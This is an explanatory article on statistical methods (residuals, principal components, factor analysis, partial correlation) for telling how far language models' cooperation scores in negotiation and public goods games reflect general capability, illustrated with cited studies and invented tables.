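# Separating cooperation from general capability in language-model scores with residuals and bifactor models

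## Why a cooperation score may mostly reflect general capability

A cooperation score is a language model's result on a test in which it deals with other agents, for example by bargaining over a price or paying into a common fund. Interest in these tests has grown because companies now let language models buy, negotiate and divide up work with little supervision. The scores are hard to interpret because language models differ widely in general capability, and those that do well in mathematics and general knowledge often do well in negotiation too. A high cooperation score may therefore reflect little more than general capability. Psychologists had the same problem with human ability tests more than a century ago, and researchers now apply the resulting statistical methods to language models.

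### How behaviour becomes a number

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation test built around real product listings. One model plays the buyer and another the seller. The buyer is given a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither is shown the other's limit. They exchange messages in ordinary language for up to ten rounds, but they make and accept offers through separate fixed commands, so a program can work out the result without guessing which price in the conversation was an actual offer.

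Suppose the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, with $40 of gains to divide. If they settle at $90, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10. Bergemann and colleagues compute how often a pair reaches a deal, what share of the gains each side takes, and how often a model accepts a price beyond its own limit. Only the deal rate comes close to measuring cooperation, since the share of the gains measures how hard a model bargains. But even the deal rate can mislead, because in roughly 35 per cent of the scenarios the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so no price suits both and any deal is a mistake.

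The public goods game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is simpler. Four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every agent, so the group receives 1.6 points in total, but the giver loses 0.6. Each agent finishes the round with 32 points if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. If one agent gives nothing while the other three give everything, it finishes with 44 points and the others with 24. A model's score is the share of its points that it contributes.

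### What else a good score requires

Both tests require several ordinary abilities. In the haggling test, a model has to remember its price limit for ten rounds while the other side argues against it, subtract one price from another, plan its concessions and issue its commands in the right form. Bergemann and colleagues treat these abilities as a prerequisite for everything they measure. A seller that accepts a price below its limit has failed to follow an instruction, whatever its attitude to the buyer. According to *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), a negotiator must also follow the structure of the dialogue and infer from it what the partner wants.

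Larger negotiations require more general capability. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six parties negotiate over five issues. Only about 55 of the 720 possible packages were acceptable to enough of the parties. To check the models' arithmetic, the researchers counted how often a model proposed a package worth less to itself than its own minimum. GPT-3.5 did so in 19 to 27 per cent of its proposals, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 in fewer than 4 per cent. Both models are long out of date, but any model that cannot add up its own points will spoil agreements, however willing it is to agree.

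Capability can also raise a deal rate in ways that have little to do with cooperation. Bergemann and colleagues found that when no price suited both sides and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, played the buyer, it drew its opponents into loss-making deals about 5 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4.1, the rate was 11.5 per cent. A raw deal rate would count these deals as successes.

Simple games are useful partly because they require less reading and planning. But the classic games are famous, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, results from simple games also generalise poorly, but in complex scenarios it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

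### Models as rows, tests as columns

Statistical methods for separating cooperation from capability start with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per test. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Mathematics (% correct) | General knowledge (% correct) | Negotiation (% of possible deals reached) | Public goods (% contributed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 52 | 60 |
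| B | 40 | 50 | 46 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 66 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 62 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 78 | 82 | 10 |
| F | 80 | 84 | 72 | 50 |

Real tables are larger, but still smaller than would be ideal. The one in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has 25 models as rows and 38 games as columns, with the games grouped into eight categories.

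A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. In the invented table, the correlation between mathematics and negotiation is 0.82, so models with higher mathematics scores mostly reach more deals. Squaring the correlation gives r squared, the share of the variance (the differences between models) in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Here r squared is 0.67, so about two thirds of the variance in negotiation is shared with mathematics. The public goods column has a correlation of −0.39 with mathematics, meaning that models with higher mathematics scores tended to contribute less, and r squared is only 0.16.

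Negotiation scores may share variance with mathematics scores because haggling involves arithmetic, or because a developer that spends more on training improves both. Either explanation would produce the same correlation. When models barely differ on a score, there is also little variation for capability to explain. In Affonso's data, the models' coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, whereas their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

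When most columns in such a table correlate positively, the same models tend to score near the top in all of them. General capability, or g, is whatever makes some models score higher than others on nearly all tests. In the invented table, it appears as a pattern across rows, with E and F doing well in mathematics, knowledge and negotiation, and A and B doing poorly in all three. Because g summarizes differences between models, it has no meaning for a single row, and a different selection of models might yield a somewhat different pattern. Analysts can't observe g directly, so they use a capability measure as a stand-in, such as a benchmark score, an index built from several benchmarks, a rating or the size of the model.

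Partialling means statistically removing the part of a score that another variable predicts. Model F reaches 72 per cent of the possible deals and model C reaches 66 per cent. The trend across all six rows predicts about 77 per cent for a model with F's mathematics score and about 60 per cent for one with C's. F is therefore about 5 points below what its capability predicts and C about 6 points above, so C ranks higher than F after partialling.

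Part of what remains after removing general capability will be measurement error rather than cooperation. A test's reliability is the share of variance in its scores that is not measurement error. A perfectly reliable test would put the models in the same order, with the same distances between them, every time. Cooperation tests are less reliable than that, partly because they include too few trials. In Affonso's data, the number of cooperation trials per model ranged from 56 to 616. If each trial were an independent yes or no, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points with 56 trials, and about 4 points with 616.

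Scores also vary with the wording and layout of the test. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. That was an extreme case, since changes that only re-rendered the same information shifted behaviour in just 8 of 71 comparisons. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the scale of the payoffs, which leaves the game formally the same, alters how often models cooperate. A tester who always lists the options in the same order and uses the same stakes will get much the same score on every run, and may miss this instability and conclude that the test is reliable.

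Random error in a cooperation test pulls its correlations towards zero, so the test looks more independent of g than it is. Partialling out capability doesn't remove this error, because a capability measure can't predict it. The unexplained third of the negotiation column above could therefore be cooperativeness, some narrower bargaining skill, or random error.

### Skill and disposition

So far, "cooperation" has meant both the skill of finding and reaching outcomes that benefit everyone involved and the disposition to seek them. A system can have one without the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*.

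Researchers differ over whether they mean to measure cooperative skill or a disposition to cooperate. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) aim to measure something close to the skill. They adapt a definition of general intelligence to define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in many settings and with many kinds of partner. A test built to that definition will overlap with the general factor, g, almost by design, and there is a serious argument that g is then part of the skill itself. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to measure the disposition, defining cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes. They treat it as separate from competitiveness, so an agent may be high on both, as a good player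 in a team sport is.

A disposition to cooperate does little without the skill to do it. In the haggling test, the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also closed the smallest share of possible deals, 86.4 per cent. This is one model among five, and it did well enough as a seller, but the result counts against the idea that an accommodating agent is automatically a good partner. Skill without the disposition is more worrying, because a capable model can see that an agreement would benefit both sides and still decline it, or see that everyone would gain from a full common pool and leave the others to fill it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that agents can use cooperative competence to exclude others.

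Capability may raise or lower a cooperation score, because it helps a model both to carry out a cooperative plan and to notice when it would gain by holding back. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game with an added stage of rewards and punishments. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed on average between 5 and 13 of their 20 tokens, and conventional models between 14 and 19. The study tested only a handful of models from 2024 and early 2025, and the pattern may not be general. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, found no such gap between reasoning and other models in six games.

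Among weak models, lower capability can also raise the cooperation score. A model that has not worked out that it could free-ride on the others' contributions may give generously, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns against taking reassurance from this kind of cooperation. The score cannot distinguish such a model from one that sees the opportunity to free-ride and declines it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) make the broader point that different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour but lead to different behaviour once conditions change. An agent that helps a copy of itself because the two share a goal should stop when their interests diverge, while an agent that values the copy's success for its own sake should continue.

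If a negotiation test mostly measures skill, its scores should have a strong positive correlation with capability. A correlation near zero in a public goods game is harder to interpret, because capability may have no influence on the score or may have two strong influences that cancel out.

### Two questions that get confused

Whether cooperation scores contain anything beyond general capability (g) is a question about the tests, and answering it requires scores from many models. The answer is how much the models still differ in cooperation after accounting for capability and measurement error. Judging whether a given model cooperates well is a separate task, which depends on what that model does in conditions like those of its intended use. Other models serve only as a standard of comparison for that judgment.

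A model can cooperate more than its general capability predicts and still cooperate less than other models. Model A in the invented table closes 52 per cent of the deals that would benefit both sides, about three points more than its mathematics score predicts, so it looks good after partialling. But it still misses nearly half of those deals. Model F closes 72 per cent, which is less than its mathematics score predicts. A company that needs a purchasing agent would choose F, and would have little reason to mind that F succeeds largely because of its general capability.

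If capability predicted nine tenths of the differences in the negotiation column, the negotiation test would add little to a mathematics exam as a way of telling models apart. Every model in the table might still be a good negotiating partner, or a bad one, so a high correlation does not show that the models are not really cooperating.

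## How general capability is measured and how closely cooperation scores follow it

How well general capability predicts a cooperation score depends on how capability is measured. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Negotiating success had a correlation of 0.93 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but only 0.53 with model size. Squaring these correlations shows that MMLU scores account for 86 per cent of the variance in negotiating success, and model size for 28 per cent.

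### The capability measures in use

The easiest way to estimate general capability is to use the score on one benchmark, such as MMLU-Pro or MATH-500. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has about 12,000 questions with up to ten possible answers each. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems. Anyone can look up the scores, or rerun the test on a model whose weights are public. But a score on one benchmark also reflects skills specific to its subject. If a developer trains a model heavily on competition problems, its MATH-500 score will rise more than its general capability, and the model will then seem to negotiate worse than its capability predicts.

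The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent. Estimating all these values together puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough of the benchmarks overlap. This is useful for studies that include both old and new models, since these often haven't been tested on the same benchmarks.

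Arena ratings come from people's votes. A visitor to the website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The ratings work like those in chess, so the gap in points between two models corresponds to an expected share of the votes. They have no maximum, which makes them useful for comparing strong models. But people vote for whatever they like, including a friendly tone or a tidy layout.

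Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, is the crudest of these measures. Developers of closed models rarely publish it, so Zhu and colleagues used an outside estimate for GPT-4o-mini. Parameter count also doesn't reflect progress in training. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) lists MMLU scores of 47.8 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 74.2 per cent for the newer, 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Size is a better guide to capability among models of the same generation from one developer. When Zhu and colleagues had six Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters bargain with one another, the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

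### Computing a first principal component

Combining scores from several benchmarks reduces the influence of what is specific to each one. One common method is to take the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models.

The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others. The analyst then chooses a weight for each benchmark, with the squared weights adding up to 1, so that the models' weighted sums have the largest possible variance. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. The weights form the leading eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. Dividing the corresponding eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks gives the share of the total variance that this first principal component captures.

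The invented table of six models has two capability columns, mathematics and general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.97. The first principal component of two positively correlated, standardised columns always gives them equal weights of 0.71. Model F is 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics and 1.44 above it in general knowledge, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.46 + 1.44), or about 2.1. Model A has the lowest score, about −2.0. The component captures 98 per cent of the variance in the two columns.

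The cooperation test has to stay out of this calculation. In the invented table, negotiation has a correlation of 0.87 with the component built from mathematics and general knowledge. If the analyst adds negotiation as a third column and recomputes the component, the correlation rises to 0.94, but only because negotiation is now partly correlated with itself. Even two unrelated columns would each have a correlation of 0.71 with their own average. The distortion shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows, but it always makes the cooperation test look more like a capability test than it is. Partialling out such a component would also remove some of the cooperation score because the component contains it.

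In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They built the component from 12 benchmarks of common sense, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and left out the safety benchmarks. The component captured 70.8 per cent of the variance across 26 chat models and 78.3 per cent across 27 base models, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation. They then correlated the models' ranking on the component with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

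Two tests that developers had used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Arena ratings therefore track general capability about as well as a typical capability benchmark does, but the correlation leaves more than half of the variance in the models' rankings unexplained. Partialling out Arena ratings may remove differences in style as well as in capability.

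Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress in safety. A developer could do the same with cooperation by training a larger model and advertising its higher negotiation score. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities, because they found it difficult to guess in advance which benchmarks would have a low one. They also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good; a test that returned random numbers would have one too.

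### One factor across 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a single number can summarise capability in recent models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, programming, following instructions, reading long documents and working as an agent.

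Factor analysis models only the variance that the benchmarks share, whereas principal component analysis summarises all of the variance in the table, including measurement error and whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares the real table with random tables of the same shape and keeps only the factors that explain more variance than chance would produce. It kept one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

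Each benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. The highest was 0.94, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the lowest was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. MMLU-Pro's loading was 0.83. The 75 per cent is the average of the ten squared loadings.

These loadings matter when a single benchmark is used to measure capability. If MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.83 with the general factor, it predicts about 68 per cent of the variance in that factor, and controlling for it leaves the other 32 per cent in place. Controlling for GPQA Diamond would leave only 11 per cent. Differences in negotiation that remain after controlling for MMLU-Pro may therefore reflect capability that MMLU-Pro does not measure.

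The ten benchmarks include no bargaining or contribution games, so the analysis doesn't show how strongly a cooperation test would load on the factor. A test can require a lot of reasoning and still be almost unrelated to the other benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models picture puzzles that require working out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A low correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence that a cooperation test measures disposition, since the test may measure a narrower skill.

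### Correlations with bargaining scores

Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiment on nine models, each of which bargained with every other as buyer and as seller. The models bargained over 50 products, with five budgets for the buyer. The researchers computed a composite score by rescaling and averaging three measures: the discount a model obtained as a buyer, its success at resisting discounts as a seller, and its total profit as a seller. The text does not give the number of models behind the correlations with capability, but it is at most the nine in the main experiment. A related comparison that uses the same composite has six.

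Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, used a simpler negotiation over one item. The seller's cost was 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer would pay at most 60. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller, below 50 as a win for the buyer, and exactly 50 or no agreement as a draw. Six models played 1,737 rounds. Jeon and colleagues conclude that models with higher benchmark scores generally negotiated better, but they don't report a correlation. They give MMLU scores for five of the six models, which is enough to calculate one.

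García and colleagues repeated the six-party negotiation of Abdelnabi and colleagues with ten models, mostly small or medium-sized with public weights. Each model played all six parties in ten games. A game counted as a success if the final package met the minimum requirements of at least five parties, including two with a veto. Eight models have both a success rate and an MMLU score, and nine have both a success rate and a GPQA score.

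The correlations for Zhu and colleagues below are the ones they report. The others follow from the scores in the two studies' own tables.

| Study | Models | Capability measure | Cooperation measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | At most 9 | MMLU | Composite of discounts and profit | 0.93 |
| Zhu and colleagues | At most 9 | MATH | Same composite | 0.87 |
| Zhu and colleagues | At most 9 | GPQA | Same composite | 0.80 |
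| Zhu and colleagues | At most 9 | Parameter count | Same composite | 0.53 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 5 | MMLU | Win rate as seller | 0.73 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 5 | MMLU | Win rate as buyer | 0.48 |
| García and colleagues | 8 | MMLU | Share of games ending in an acceptable deal | 0.51 |
| García and colleagues | 9 | GPQA | Share of games ending in an acceptable deal | 0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive, but they are too unstable to support a single estimate. The two figures for García and colleagues come from nearly the same games. Across the eight models that have both benchmark scores, GPQA scores correlate with success at 0.31. Adding the ninth, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with an unusual mix of abilities, lowers this to 0.05. It scored 49 per cent on GPQA, better than most of the others, but reached no deals. In nearly half of the rounds, it proposed a package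 worth less to itself than its own minimum.

Among the outliers in Jeon and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same MMLU score, at 85.4 and 85.9 per cent, but as sellers GPT-4 Turbo won 8 per cent of its rounds and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 60 per cent. MMLU doesn't capture whatever separates the two models. The benchmark scores are also a weak point, because Jeon and colleagues cite model-comparison websites for them and developers often test their models under different conditions.

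Both price-haggling studies found that the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. In Zhu and colleagues' study, average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points between buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, and by 14.9 points between sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. In the other study, win rates ranged from 5 to 68 per cent for sellers and from 42 to 66 per cent for buyers. The same game can therefore show a stronger or weaker link with capability depending on whether researchers score sellers or buyers.

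Changing the prompt can also move scores by as much as the gaps between models. GPT-4o Mini's success rate was 30 per cent when García and colleagues removed all the step-by-step reasoning instructions from its prompt, and 70 or 80 per cent with various combinations of those instructions. Its MMLU score was the same throughout. Ten games per prompt is too few for a precise comparison, but a difference this large would reorder the models in the table.

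### Saturated benchmarks and narrow ranges

A benchmark is saturated when the models under comparison score close to its maximum. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3 per cent on MATH-500. With 500 questions, a score of about 97 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, so chance can easily reverse the order of two models that score 96 and 98. A cooperation test can therefore seem independent of capability among strong models because MATH-500 no longer ranks them reliably. MMLU-Pro is less saturated, but the leading models were already scoring close to 90 per cent by the end of 2025.

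Broader measures stay informative for longer as models improve. Epoch can add harder benchmarks to its index, and Arena's ratings have no upper limit. A first principal component, however, is limited by the benchmarks used to compute it. The 12 that Ren and colleagues used in 2024 included GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which strong models now make few mistakes. If an analyst applied the same benchmarks to the best current models, much of the remaining variation could be noise.

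A narrow range of models weakens a correlation even when both tests work perfectly. Suppose that capability and negotiation have a correlation r across all models, and that a researcher selects a group in which the standard deviation of capability is only a fraction u of the original. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, the correlation in the group will be

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

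A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.55 when the spread in capability is half the original, and to 0.32 when it is a quarter. Capability still affects negotiation exactly as before, but the models differ less in capability, so other influences account for a larger share of the remaining differences in their negotiation scores.

Correlations rise, by contrast, when a study includes a few very weak models. In Jeon and colleagues' data, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest MMLU score, 78.9 per cent, while the other four models scored between 85.4 and 88.7. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.54 for sellers and from 0.48 to about −0.35 for buyers, so the positive correlation for buyers depends on that one model. Similarly, in García and colleagues' results, the correlation between MMLU score and reaching a deal falls from 0.51 for all eight models to −0.08 for the five that scored above 80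 per cent. Part of this may be chance, because each model played few games.

These cases make it harder to generalise from the 0.93 that Zhu and colleagues reported. Their nine models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to o3, released in 2025. A company choosing among this year's leading models would be comparing a much narrower range of capability, so exam scores would probably predict much less about how those models negotiate.

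Cooperation scores can also have too little range. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two similar games. When the models played each game only once, five of the six almost always chose the selfish option. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. With results like these, any correlation with capability would depend almost entirely on GPT-4o.

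### Why capability raises some scores and lowers others

The high correlations above come from tests that measure how well a model wins. Every part of Zhu and colleagues' composite measures how much of the money a model gets, and they describe the game as zero-sum because a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. The abilities that haggling requires all help a model get a better price, so the composite's correlation with MMLU is unsurprising. The composite leaves out the deal rate, which would be closer to a measure of cooperation. GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator of the nine models, closed more deals than average at every budget level, while o3, the strongest, closed fewer.

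Closing deals doesn't make GPT-3.5 a good partner, because some of those deals were mistakes. The lowest budget in the experiment was 20 per cent below the seller's cost, so no deal at that budget could suit both sides. GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget as a buyer in about 6 per cent of all negotiations and went below cost as a seller in about 6 per cent. The rates for o3 were 2.7 and 0.5 per cent. A raw deal rate would reward some of these mistakes, which would make its correlation with capability too low or even negative.

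Jeon and colleagues also told the models what sort of negotiator to be, which gives a more direct check on what a win rate measures. Sellers with no assigned character won 33 per cent of their rounds. Those told to be cooperative won 16 per cent, and those told to be competitive won 65 per cent. If the win rate measured cooperation, an instruction to cooperate should have raised it. Nearly all rounds ended in a deal, so the models hardly differed in the part of the game that benefits both sides, and their scores mostly reflect how the two sides split the gains.

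Cooperating in a contribution game takes little skill, and greater capability may only help a model notice that it would gain by contributing less. Cooperation scores can therefore have a weak or negative relationship with capability. Yadav and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16 in a setting where the helper loses nothing by helping.

Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies, including the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, for the claim that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Their own results only partly support it. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot games with its reasoning mode on and off, and so did a fairly small Qwen model without a reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would narrow the gap between models with and without reasoning.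 In their data, the difference in cooperation is between GPT-4o and newer models.

The results are also harder to interpret because the prompts told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has therefore followed its instructions. GPT-4o's cooperation looks more like a mistake than generosity, because in some of its written reasoning it recognised that one action was always better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contribution games measure a model's disposition to cooperate only when the prompt leaves the model free to choose its own goal.

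The same experiment also included conditions in which cooperation was profitable. In one, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone else had also handed over their decision. In another, they could agree on contracts, which set payments that depended on what each player did. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the earnings so that a player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. GPT-4o, which had cooperated most when cooperation was a losing move, earned the least in these conditions. It averaged 0.24 with a mediator and 0.45 with contracts, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the six models together.

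Capability can therefore correlate negatively with cooperation in one game, and a small change to that game's rules can make capability an advantage. The results with mediators and contracts are consistent with the idea that more capable models gain more from agreements, but six models are too few to establish this, and other conditions did not follow the pattern. When players changed partners every round and could see a new partner's past actions, the small Qwen model earned the most, at 0.40, and Gemini without reasoning earned the least, at 0.20, though both figures have wide uncertainty.

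### A negotiation that one agent can complete alone

A test can also track capability because it hardly requires the models to interact. In the six-party negotiation of Abdelnabi and colleagues, each party has its own secret scores for the possible outcomes, and the parties talk for several rounds before one of them, the lead negotiator, proposes a final package. García and colleagues noticed that the public description of the game reveals a lot about those secret scores. A model told that the other parties include a tourism department and an environmental league can guess much of what they want.

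To test this, García and colleagues had the lead negotiator work alone, with no information from the other parties. In one version, it received the opening proposal, reasoned about it once and named a final package. In the other, it reviewed its own reasoning for six rounds before deciding. The program then checked the package against the secret minimums of all six parties, as in the full game. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already tried a version without conversation, but the parties took turns improving the package using their own secret scores, so information still passed between them.

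They ran it on most of the game's variants with GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 2.5 32B, the two models they judged best in the full game. They left out the variants in which one party tries to sabotage the agreement, because sabotage requires communication. In many of the scenarios, the lone negotiator did about as well as the full group.

The rules help to explain why. Only the lead negotiator can propose the final package. The other parties accept it automatically if it meets their minimum, so they can affect the outcome only by persuading the lead negotiator during the discussion. A lead negotiator model that can infer the other five parties' preferences from a page of description and add up its own points correctly may not need persuading.

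For weaker models, the same benchmark partly measures whether they can follow its format. Models had to use tags to separate their private plans from their public statements. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters failed to finish 60 per cent of its games, and two thirds of its answers broke the rules for separating public from private text. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters failed to finish 80 per cent of its games. The score therefore depends on following instructions among the weakest models, and may depend on inference from the game's description among the strongest. General capability helps with both, so the benchmark would probably correlate with MMLU even if other parties would see no difference in how cooperative the models were.

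## Regression residuals and what they leave behind

The simplest way to remove general capability from a language model's cooperation score is to predict the score from capability and subtract the prediction. The difference is the language model's residual. The calculation can be done in a spreadsheet, but residuals can consist largely of measurement error and can still reflect some general capability.

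### Calculating a residual

This example uses five invented models, unrelated to the six in the earlier table, whose capability and cooperation scores both run from 0 to 100. The analyst first fits a straight line that predicts cooperation from capability. The usual method, ordinary least squares, minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors.

Mean capability is 60 and mean cooperation is 53. To find the slope, the analyst multiplies each model's distance from the capability mean by its distance from the cooperation mean, adds the five products, and divides the total by the sum of the squared distances in capability. The slope is 800 / 1,000, or 0.8. The line passes through both means, so the predicted cooperation score is 5 + 0.8 × capability.

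| Model | Capability | Cooperation | Predicted cooperation | Residual | Rank by cooperation | Rank by residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 37 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 45 | +5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 53 | −8 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 61 | +9 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 65 | 69 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

Model E has the second-highest cooperation score, but it falls to fourth when ranked by residual, because it scored 65 and the regression line predicts 69 for such a capable model. Model A moves from last to third. The calculation can't show whether D's extra 9 points reflect real cooperative skill.

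The residuals add up to zero, so they only compare the models with one another. If every model became 20 points more cooperative, the line would rise by 20 points and the residuals would stay the same. Small differences between residuals also mean little. If each cooperation score is the percentage of successes in 100 independent trials, the scores of A and E each have a margin of error of about 9 points, while their residuals differ by only 2 points.

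A residual can also be very similar to the score it came from. If capability and cooperation correlate at r, the residuals correlate at √(1 − r²) with the original cooperation scores. In the example, r is 0.88, so this correlation is 0.48. In the public goods column of the earlier table, r was −0.39, so it would be 0.92, and removing capability would hardly change the ranking.

Elman, Vogel and colleagues (2022) examined the same problem in Alzheimer's research in *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience*. Some researchers predict people's memory scores from the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease, and interpret a positive residual as resilience. Among 839 people, memory had a correlation of 0.56 with hippocampal volume and 0.83 with the residuals. Anything related to memory will therefore tend to look related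 to resilience. Similarly, a finding that cooperation residuals predict some outcome may show little more than that cooperation scores predict it.

### Capability as a covariate

Analysts often want to know whether cooperation predicts something else once capability is held constant. Kumar and colleagues, for example, ask whether behaviour in games predicts teamwork. Suppose that teams made up of copies of models A to E complete 40, 45, 55, 70 and 60 per cent of their joint tasks. The analyst can predict these results from both scores at once, with capability as a covariate, meaning an additional predictor that the analyst includes in order to control for it. Least squares then gives

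team result = 12.5 + 0.25 × capability + 0.5 × cooperation.

If two models are equally capable but one scores 10 points higher on cooperation, the equation predicts that the higher-scoring model will complete 5 per cent more of the tasks.

Predicting the team results from the five cooperation residuals alone gives the same coefficient, 95 / 190 = 0.5. This is an instance of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which follows from the algebra of least squares and needs no assumptions about where the data came from.

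According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), taking residuals of the predictor is crucial, while taking residuals of the outcome is optional. An analyst who removes capability only from the team results, then regresses what remains on the original cooperation scores, gets a slope of 0.11 instead of 0.5. This mistake always multiplies the coefficient by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between cooperation and capability, so the coefficient shrinks most when the two are closely related.

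The two routes can give different standard errors for the coefficient. If an analyst removes capability from both variables and then runs an ordinary regression on the residuals, the software doesn't count the values estimated in the first step. With the five invented models, it would report a standard error of 0.36 instead of the correct 0.51. With 25 models, the reported standard error would be only about 4 per cent too small. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the correction.

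Elman and colleagues advise against computing residuals first. They recommend putting the original variables into one model, with interaction terms if the analyst wants to know whether one variable changes the effect of another. In cooperation research, this also shows readers that the predictor is the cooperation score, controlling for capability, rather than a new quantity.

A partial correlation expresses the same relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the correlation between the residuals of cooperation and the residuals of the outcome, after removing capability from both. If r_cz is the correlation between cooperation and the outcome, and r_cx and r_zx are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

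(r_cz − r_cx r_zx) / √((1 − r_cx²)(1 − r_zx²)).

A semipartial correlation removes capability from cooperation but not from the outcome, so the second factor under the square root disappears. In the example, the partial correlation is 0.57 and the semipartial is 0.29. Squaring the semipartial gives 0.08, which is the increase in explained variance when cooperation joins capability as a predictor, from 74 to 82 per cent. Squaring the partial gives 0.32, which means that cooperation accounts for about a third of the variance that capability left unexplained. A reader who sees only the partial correlation could easily overestimate how much the cooperation test adds.

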